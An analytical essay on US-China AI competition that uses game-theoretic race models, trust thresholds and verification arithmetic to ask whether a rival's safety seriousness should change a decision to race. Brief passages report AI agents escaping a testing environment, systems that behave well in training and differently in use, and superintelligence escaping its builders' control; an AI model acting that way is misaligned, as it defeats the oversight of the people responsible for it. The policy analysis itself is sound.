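# Whether a Rival's Seriousness about AI Safety Should Change a Country's Decision to Race, and What Trust and Verification Do for Agreement

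## What the question is and the terms it needs

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and each worries that the other will pull ahead. Many AI researchers also worry that very capable systems could cause a disaster that no country would escape. Slower and more careful development ought to make such a disaster less likely, but a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Some officials, executives and commentators conclude that caution is worthwhile only when the rival is cautious too, and they say the rival is not.

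In a TIME opinion piece, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI argues against a view he sums up as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" In Tse's account, its supporters reason that regulation would make the United States lose ground in an arms race, and that since China supposedly gives safety no priority, racing ahead, even recklessly, is safer in the long run. Tse thinks this view is wrong about China, citing new rules and tests there, and dangerous as a guide to policy.

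People in Washington have made this argument before, usually in a milder form. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", who in early 2025 praised Donald Trump for cancelling the previous administration's AI order because it had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". A year earlier, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded similarly to a public call in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence, pointing to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026)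 uses that response to illustrate the case against stopping alone.

Strictly, these are claims that China will keep developing AI, not that it will be careless. A rival can develop AI at full speed and still take great care. It can also write many rules that do nothing about the gravest risks.

The American and Chinese governments each see the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from the week before a planned summit. Trump had warned that regulating AI would help China. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown on safety grounds and, in the same essay, asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. China's foreign ministry replied with a charge of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".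 According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Chinese officials regard America as the main source of AI-safety threats. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that "certain countries" could now use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

The American complaint is that China will not be careful, so American care is wasted. The Chinese complaint is more often that American talk of safety is a pretext for preserving an American lead, so joining in would be naive. Both complaints make the other side's conduct a reason not to slow down. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates a blog post that comes closer to the American complaint, by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu wrote that if he held up his own company's work, other companies' models would develop all the same, so he had no choice but to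 join "the cruel arms race". He added that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone.

### The competitors and the contest

Few states could build the most advanced AI systems, because doing so takes laboratories, data centres and access to chip factories on a very large scale. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the United States and China as the two major driving forces of frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues model only two players, though the world has more than two powers, because computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated. There are also smaller efforts, and a 2020 count found 72 research programmes in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.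 But the United States and China are the countries whose choices most affect each other. The reasoning would apply to any pair of rivals, whichever one is deciding whether to race.

The United States and China compete with unequal amounts of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Analysts measure compute in chips or in total operations. China has about a seventh as much as the United States, by one estimate in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. American export restrictions explain part of the gap, although Washington has loosened them more than once.

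A country races when it develops more capable AI as fast as possible to be ahead of a rival, and accepts having less time for safety work as a result. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race to build it to take money and people away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make joint safety research harder. A country can want to lead without racing in this sense. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without a crash programme to be the first to build superintelligence.

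A country holds back when it develops AI more slowly, or under stricter safety conditions, than it could. In 2026, doing this deliberately came to be called "pacing", and Amodei wrote of "global pacing" that would need China's cooperation. The most drastic form is a moratorium, in which a country stops one line of development altogether. Holding back can also be as small as a delay for testing before a company releases a model.

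Two possible outcomes make the race high-stakes. One is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could confer this only if it brought a very rapid jump in military power and could also defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent, since a gradual gain would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Analysts disagree about whether any AI could do that. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts who expect spies to erase any lead. Even if no country can gain such an advantage, the fear that a rival will can still drive policy.

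The other outcome is a shared catastrophe, an AI disaster that harms every country no matter who caused it. Roussel and colleagues call the loss of control over a superintelligent system a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and the rival. Its likelihood is also contested. They cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. For the argument about China, the important points are that such a catastrophe could begin in either country and would also harm the winner of a race.

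### Three questions in one sentence

"China doesn't care about AI safety, so why should we?" combines three questions. Is the rival careful? Should the answer change what one's own country does? Can the two countries agree to hold back?

Evidence about laws, tests and laboratories can help a government judge whether a rival is careful, but it does not determine how the government should respond. A government that judges its rival reckless might race for fear of a reckless winner, or hold back because it believes a second reckless developer would make a shared catastrophe even more likely. A government that judges its rival careful might relax, or it might race anyway because even a careful rival could dictate terms if it had a decisive strategic advantage. Tse's title links the fact about China to the American duty with the word "So", but a reader could accept all of his evidence and still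 ask why the duty follows.

Agreement is a separate matter, because it does not require either side to think well of the other. A column in the Jewish World Review argued that talks should aim for mutual visibility rather than trust in Beijing, with each side learning enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing in response, that suspicion stops being an excuse for recklessness. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects domestic decisions made out of self-interest to matter more than anything the two governments agree on. It still sees value in engagement, partly because each side would learn which safety practices the other uses. Two countries might also both want restraint but fail to arrange it. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, but concede that one could still fail without a way to check compliance.

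A country can also care about safety without seeking agreement or restraint. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety even if it never trusts China, never shares its best models and never slows its own development.

### What "safety" means

People who say that a country does or does not take AI safety seriously may have quite different dangers in mind.

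Some mean loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Designers may give a system the wrong objective, or a system may behave well in training for reasons its designers do not understand and then behave differently in use. The system could do great harm as a by-product of some other aim, without being hostile. Small episodes have already alarmed officials. In September 2026, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its AI agents had escaped their testing environment.

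Others mean the prevention of misuse, where the system obeys a user who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The two countries release their models differently, and each country's approach looks careless to the other. Leading American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers, where they can refuse dangerous requests. Many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Hall observes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the spread of such models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Chinese developers reply that openness lets security teams inspect a model and adapt it for defence. According to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the Chinese authorities worry instead about closed American models,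 such as Anthropic's Mythos.

"Safety" can also mean control of political content. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China's first binding AI rules aimed to stop AI from disrupting the censorship system, and regulators only later extended them to issues such as psychological harm to users and job losses. Chen's essay of September 2026 mixed several of these concerns. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen named six principal risks from AI, including danger to China's political regime.

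A government can take one of these dangers seriously and do little about another. An official who tests a chatbot for forbidden opinions learns little about whether a more capable system would evade its operators. Rules that require such tests may still bear on the larger risks, since a state that already makes companies submit models for inspection could, in principle, inspect them for other dangers. But a long list of regulations does not by itself show concern about catastrophe, any more than an American company's precautions against hackers show that it could control a superintelligent system. Safety seriousness, in the narrower sense that matters for the decision to race, is how much a state will sacrifice to reduce severe AI risks, whatever its leaders say about them.

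### Governments, companies and researchers

"China" and "America" are also loose names for the parties. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked for a global slowdown and the American president refused. An observer in Beijing could have found evidence there both for and against the view that America was serious about safety.

In China, too, the state's aims need to be distinguished from those of its companies. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first. Transformer notes that the government's AI+ Initiative, its broadest plan for the technology, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI, and *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* describes Chinese laboratories as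 no less focused on superintelligence than their American rivals. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the state can plan to spread AI through the economy while companies pursue more advanced systems. It is less clear how long Beijing would let them do so.

Researchers and policy advisers form a third group, with less power than either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association a victory for Chinese advocates who had long warned of catastrophic risk, but left open how much influence the association would have in a system committed to development. American policy can weaken such advocates. Transformer reports that a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening of the US AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for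 safeguards.

Whether a rival's companies, government or scientists matter most depends on the question. An accident would most likely start in a company's systems, so company practice is the most direct evidence of whether a rival is careful. Only a government can bind all of a country's companies and sign an agreement with another state. Warnings from scientists show that some people in the country understand the danger, but this is weaker evidence than what its companies or government do.

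### Two dilemmas, and verification

Much of the disagreement about racing is about which of two situations the countries are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Learning that its rival is holding back gives a country no reason to do the same, since it only makes the lead easier to take. In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. The older name comes from a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but will hunt a hare if he doubts that his partner will help.

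Evidence about the rival therefore matters more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, it can settle whether to race if it shows what the rival will do. Proof that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI would help an American president only to the extent that it showed they would act on that fear. Katzke and Futerman think a contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing is so dangerous that neither country would want to race against a rival that had stopped. Defenders of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, often without using the term.

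When states lack confidence in each other, they may turn to verification, which means procedures for checking that another party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. In Katzke and Futerman's account, verification does not change either side's preferences, and each would still race if it saw the other racing. But cheating would be visible and would lead the other side to race, so neither would have a reason to start. The obstacle is that a state opening its data centres to show it is not building superintelligence may also reveal what its armed forces use them for.

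## How a rival's caution changes what a country gains by racing

Suppose a government has no agreement with its rival and must decide whether to race. It can estimate but not influence what the rival will do. People who think China's carelessness settles the matter usually assume this situation, and a short calculation can test their argument. The problem is harder when each side reacts to the other's choice.

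### A calculation for one country

The calculation needs four numbers. Let q be the country's chance of being first to build very powerful AI. Let a be the chance that its own victory ends in a shared catastrophe, and b the chance that the rival's victory does. The country values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a safe victory by the rival at v. If v is 0.5, the country would as soon see the rival win safely as toss a coin between its own safe victory and a catastrophe. The expected value of a policy is then

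q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)v

The first term is what the country expects from its own victory, and the second is what it expects from the rival's. Racing raises both q and a. A careless rival has a high b.

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. A country that holds back has a 0.6 chance of arriving first and a 0.1 chance that its victory ends in catastrophe. Racing raises these to 0.8 and 0.3, and v is 0.5. The expected value of the country's own victory therefore rises from 0.54 to 0.56, a gain of 0.02. But racing also lowers the rival's chance of winning by 0.2, which reduces the expected value of a rival victory to the country by 0.2(1 − b)v. This loss is 0.01 against a careless rival, with b at 0.9, so racing is slightly better, but it is 0.08 against a careful rival, with b at 0.2, so holding back is clearly better.

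| Rival | Policy | Own safe victory | Rival's safe victory | Catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (b = 0.9) | Hold back | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Careless (b = 0.9) | Race | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Careful (b = 0.2) | Hold back | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Careful (b = 0.2) | Race | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The familiar argument is therefore partly right. Racing doubles the chance of catastrophe if the rival is careful, but doesn't change it if the rival is careless, because racing then only replaces some of the rival's accidents with the country's own.

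However, the advantage of racing against the careless rival is very small. If racing raised a to 0.32 instead of 0.30, holding back would be better even against that rival, and no government can estimate the danger of its own AI programme that precisely. The advantage of holding back against a careful rival is six times as large, so it would remain even if the estimates were much less accurate.

### When the rival's record makes no difference

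Some governments may think a safe victory by the rival would be no better than a catastrophe, so for them v is 0. Racing gains them the same 0.02 in both cases, because the rival's caution doesn't change what its victory is worth to them. As long as the other numbers stay the same, such a government has no reason to study Chinese safety rules before deciding whether to race.

The rival's record also doesn't matter if racing is dangerous enough. If racing raised a to 0.35, the value of the country's own victory would fall from 0.54 to 0.52. The country would lose by racing even without counting the rival's lost chances of a safe victory, so holding back would be better for any v of zero or more, whether the rival is careful or careless.

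With the original numbers, racing is better against the careless rival whenever v is below 1, but better against the careful rival only when v is below 0.125. If a government's v lies between those figures, its better choice depends on which rival it faces, so the record matters. Analysts disagree strongly about how bad a Chinese lead would be, and so about the value of v.

The effect reverses if v is negative, meaning the country prefers a catastrophe to a safe victory by its rival. If v is −0.5, the country gains 0.03 by racing against the careless rival and 0.10 by racing against the careful one, because the careful rival's victory is more likely to be safe. If racing also raised a to 0.35, the country would do better to hold back against the careless rival and race against the careful one. Evidence that China takes safety seriously would give such a government more reason to race.

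A preference like this sounds deranged, and theorists usually set it aside. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mentions teams that hate each other enough to prefer disaster to the other's triumph, but leaves them out of its model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that competitors may risk extinction to avoid defeat, and gives the Cold War as an example. Each superpower saw the other's nuclear arsenal as a threat to its survival and kept building more dangerous weapons, though neither wanted the result. A state that thinks defeat is merely as bad as catastrophe will also accept a large risk to avoid defeat, so a negative v is not needed to explain that history.

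### A careful rival is usually slower

So far the rival's caution has changed only b, but it would probably change q as well. Rendall and colleagues write that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, and they warn that people who abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. If so, a rival that takes precautions slows down somewhat, and the other country can be careful with less damage to its own chance of getting there first.

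Suppose that, against a slower rival, the country has a 0.75 chance of arriving first if it holds back and 0.85 if it races. Racing adds little to its chances but is as dangerous as before, so it lowers the expected value of the country's own victory from 0.675 to 0.595. Holding back is now better even for a government that puts no value on a safe rival victory (v = 0). A rival's caution can therefore matter to such a government, but only because it slows the rival down.

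The same restraint can also make racing more attractive. A rival that has paused for tests may be easy to leave behind, and a sprint might then raise the country's chance of arriving first from 0.6 to 0.95. For a government with v at 0.25 facing the careful rival, racing at the original odds gains 0.02 and loses 0.04, so it does better to hold back. With the sprint available, racing gains 0.125 and loses 0.07, so racing becomes the better choice. Which effect is stronger depends on how much racing adds to the country's chance of winning, which a government cannot learn from evidence that the rival is sincere.

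### What a close race does to the leader

The calculation takes the danger of each country's AI as given. In formal race models, the danger depends on how much safety competitors choose to give up for speed.

Armstrong and colleagues model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds, so enmity is 1 − v in the terms used above. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

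When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety below the leader's by more than the lead. If the leader's safety is s, its lead is d and enmity is e, overtaking is worth at most s − d to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = d/e. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would lower its own safety and overtake. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader a safety level of 0.2, and so an 80% chance of disaster. Halving enmity lowers that chance to 60%. A leader whose lead is at least as large as enmity can be completely safe.

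Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity at 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk rises to one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows neither capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it. If it knows only its own, it takes risks when that capability is low, so a dangerous win requires both teams to be weak. When both capabilities are public, a dangerous win requires only that they be close. The ranking can change, though. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.4, the risk is 73% with public knowledge and 82% with private knowledge.

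The information in the model is about capability, not about whether a rival runs safety tests or intends to keep a promise, so a government would be wrong to conclude from this that it should keep its rival in the dark. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements. Their model also cannot show how to treat a reckless rival differently from a cautious one, because all the teams have the same enmity and the same view of disaster. One team takes more precautions than another only because of what it knows about the capabilities in the race.

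*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model, two states compete, and better performance raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A parameter called decisiveness sets how steeply the chance rises. At a decisiveness of 1, a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a state about a 52% chance of winning, and at 6 it gives about 65%. As decisiveness grows without limit, the race becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

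Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves the chance of winning more. They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier when decisiveness rises above 6. Below that, it is safer, because states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less.

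Their historical cases show how misjudging a rival's position can do harm. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American total was above 1,000. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the authors chose them to fit its categories.

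One extension of the model comes closest to the argument about China. It allows states to differ in how much they mind a disaster, and assumes that autocracies mind it less than democracies do. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocratic rival than it would against another democracy, because the rival is cutting corners. That is roughly what people who ask "why should we?" propose. In the model, this response adds to the risk the rival has created. The assumption about autocracies rests on evidence about casualties in war, which is weak support for a claim about how Beijing would treat an AI disaster.

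In another extension, the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, as they would if both countries ran dangerous tests during the race. Each country then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. The one-country calculation omits this effect because only the winner can cause a catastrophe in it. A government that relied on that calculation would pay too little attention to accidents by the losing country.

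Emery-Xu and colleagues treat decisiveness as a fixed number that both states know. Real governments have to guess it, and a government that believes progress will be rapid and certain has a reason to cut corners even if that belief is wrong. During the race for the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident of success, and the United States later went ahead with its first nuclear test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

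### Laggards and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a wide lead is not always safer when the race runs over time. In its model, two states learn about a technology, and in every period each has some chance of advancing to the next of three levels of knowledge. At the highest level, the technology is safe. A state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

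In this model, a state that is far behind and has only weak technology gives up, and the danger is low. A state that is behind but has a fair chance may gamble on a version of the technology it does not understand. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at less risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a close race can be safer than an unequal one if the rivals are highly adversarial and the trailing state is fairly capable. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the trailing state is weak, the unequal race is safer.

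By this logic, American export controls on chips might either leave China too far behind to compete or leave it close enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and think reducing enmity may work better.

In their model, a careful state may also deploy a risky technology early to stop a reckless rival from deploying one first. This is the strongest version of the claim that a careless rival justifies racing. This reason to race depends on an accident harming other states too, and it disappears in a variant where an accident harms only the state that caused it.

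Another finding is that safety research does not always help, because making a powerful technology somewhat safer can persuade states to use it when they would otherwise have waited. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their strongest version if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, neither deploys its strongest version before reaching the safe level. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy their strongest, most dangerous versions. When enmity is high, states are more often willing to deploy them anyway, so better safety is more likely to reduce the total risk.

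These results are close to a best case. Where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the least risk of disaster, and they assume each state can see exactly how much the other knows. A government that relied on such a model would have to be confident about its rival's technical position and about whether the rival had given up or was preparing to gamble.

### Responding to an unsafe opponent

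In a simpler family of models, players repeatedly choose between SAFE and UNSAFE development. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a SAFE player spends resources on precautions and advances one step per round, while an UNSAFE player skips them and advances faster but may lose everything in a disaster. The first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize, and players who finish together share it.

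Suppose that UNSAFE development is one and a half times as fast as SAFE development, and that the prize is worth far more than any earnings along the way. Two SAFE players then do better than two UNSAFE ones if the risk of disaster is above one third. But an UNSAFE player who meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize if no disaster happens. As players imitate those who do well, UNSAFE development tends to spread if the risk is below about 78%. When the risk is between one third and about 78%, UNSAFE development therefore tends to spread even though everyone would be better off if all players chose SAFE.

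This game would mislead a government worried about losing control of AI, because a disaster in the game harms only the player who took the risk. A careful country therefore has nothing to fear from a careless rival's accident, which removes the main reason for caring about b. Cimpeanu and colleagues also find that unsafe development becomes less common when some players have many more connections than others. That finding may be useful for regulating an industry, but it has little bearing on a rivalry between two great powers.

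In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the game in pairs. An UNSAFE move advanced a player by 1.5 steps and a SAFE move by 1. A player who always chose UNSAFE faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. They had expected players to be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

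The 338 participants were more likely to choose UNSAFE after their opponent had done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the fullest statistical models. Players who were behind also chose UNSAFE more often than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the evidence is exploratory, and the players were individuals risking their own winnings. Still, the players responded to their opponents' carelessness even though it did not make their own unsafe moves less risky. Officials may also feel more inclined to race when a rival is careless, but that inclination is not evidence that racing serves their country.

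### How large the lead is

In several of these models, the size of the lead affects how much safety a country gives up. Estimates of the American lead over China usually use the gap between closed and open-weight AI models as a proxy. This is reasonable because the strongest public closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot. An Anthropic model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so China led the US in open-weight models by about three months.

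Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight group. In May, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months on its general capability index. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that slightly older Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on a different index at its launch in October, and that only one model scored higher, at 58.

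The choice of test explains some of this variation. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the smaller figures may understate how far open-weight models lag.

A lead of three to seven months is short in calendar time, but whether it is narrow in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends on how much time safety takes, because the model's scale is set so that complete safety lowers a country's score by one unit. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and a country can trade time for safety at a constant rate. A leader 93 days ahead could then adopt every precaution if all of them together took 93 days or less. If they took a year, it would adopt only about a quarter of them. In such a race,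 the rival's caution helps the leader considerably, since a rival that slows down makes the lead longer.

All these figures describe publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lead in unreleased systems would matter more in a race to superintelligence, but outsiders cannot measure it. Each government can follow the other country's products almost to the day and still be badly wrong about what that country's laboratories are training, as the US Air Force was about Soviet missiles.

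## When two distrustful rivals can both hold back

In the calculation for one country, the rival's conduct was a fact to estimate. Now let both governments choose. Each decides whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other has decided, and each possible result has a value to it:

- R if both hold back
- T if it races while the other holds back
- P if both race
- S if it holds back while the other races

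R, T, P and S stand for reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff. We assume for now that P is greater than S, so a country that expects its rival to race would rather race too.

### How much trust is enough

Let p be the probability, in one government's judgement, that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to that government, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better when

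p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what the country gains by matching a restrained rival instead of exploiting it. The right side is what it loses by being the only one to stop. Each is weighted by its probability. If R is greater than T, there is a trust threshold, the lowest p at which holding back is the better choice:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

If R = 10, T = 7, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4. A government that thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back should hold back too, and one that puts the chance at 30% should race, even though both have the same preferences.

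The threshold can be high even when mutual restraint is far better than a mutual race. If T is 9.5 instead of 7, the threshold rises to 0.8. If T stays at 7 but S falls to −3, because being left behind is worse, the threshold rises to about 0.63. In all three cases, mutual restraint is worth five times as much as a mutual race.

If T is greater than R, as in the prisoner's dilemma, no level of trust is enough to make holding back the better choice. With T at 11, a government that is certain its rival will hold back gets 11 by racing and 10 by holding back.

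### What detection changes

Suppose T is still 11, but each country has a chance d of catching the other cheating in time, in which case both race. A country that cheats then expects 11(1 − d) + 2d, or 11 − 9d. If d is above 1/9, this is less than the 10 it would get by holding back. More generally, holding back is better when d exceeds (T − R)/(T − P). Even poor detection can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

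Detection also protects the country that holds back, because if it discovers the cheating in time, it can race too and get 2 instead of 0. Its expected payoff is then 2d if the rival cheats. With both changes, the trust threshold is (2 − 2d)/(1 + 7d). The numbers below are again illustrative.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Value of cheating | Value of holding back against a cheat | Trust threshold |
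|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | No level is enough |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.2 | No level is enough |
| 0.2 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.06 |

A country that catches half of all cheating in time can hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, but a country that catches only a fifth must be fairly confident that its rival won't. This arithmetic assumes that there are no false alarms and that a country that discovers cheating will start to race.

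### What a government has to believe

Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* treats trust as a belief about the other side's preferences. A trustworthy state, in Kydd's sense, would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the terms used here, its R is greater than its T.

Two trustworthy states can still end up racing. Suppose a government is 70% sure that its rival is trustworthy, but thinks a trustworthy rival has only a 50% chance of trusting it enough to hold back. Its p is then 0.35, below the earlier example's threshold of 0.4, so it should race even though its rival is probably trustworthy. A government therefore has to consider how its own conduct looks to its rival, as well as how to interpret the rival's conduct.

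Self-protection can make this worse. The political scientist Robert Jervis described a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to make itself safer leaves another feeling less safe, and the other responds in kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, note that this happens especially when states cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Large data centres are hard to tell apart in this way, because a government that planned to cheat would build one, but so might a government that wanted insurance against its rival's cheating.

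### Which game the race is

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue briefly in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. They define a country's security as its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a positive "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a country that adds safety while its rival races loses security. Both countries then cut safety to the minimum. They justify the formula by arguing that defeat by a more capable opponent is an immediate danger, while the danger from misaligned AI is further off.

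The formula has no term for catastrophe, so racing always improves a country's score, whatever it does to the chance that anyone survives. If the coefficient is below 1, both countries score higher when both race than when both hold back, so neither would want mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a dilemma only if one counts the safety that the formula leaves out.

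The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows how counting the risk of disaster changes the game. In a single round, two UNSAFE players each earned 2 and two SAFE players each earned 1, which is a deadlock. Over a whole race, two players who always chose SAFE each expected 59, while two who always chose UNSAFE each expected 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both players were therefore better off choosing SAFE together only if the risk was above about 13%. In the group that faced a 10% risk, two UNSAFE players would still have done slightly better than two SAFE ones.

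Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race is a trust dilemma. It assumes, as supporters of racing usually do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reason that a rival that saw the project coming would then have grounds to attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if the builders lost control. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, which for the United States could mean the end of the democracy that the race was meant to defend. A country would face these dangers even if it raced alone, so T is low.

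In Katzke and Futerman's example, the payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, when read in the order that fits their definition of a trust dilemma. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect, because the confidence a state needs falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a mutual race. This holds only if racing alone (T) stays much less valuable than mutual restraint (R), as it does in their account, because the dangers also fall on a country that races alone.

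The weaker step is their claim that a "non-negligible" probability of these disasters is enough to make both states prefer not to build. Another of their examples suggests otherwise. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. On those numbers, it would stop only if it were more than 90% sure of China's restraint. The danger therefore has to be large, and several models offer estimates of how large.

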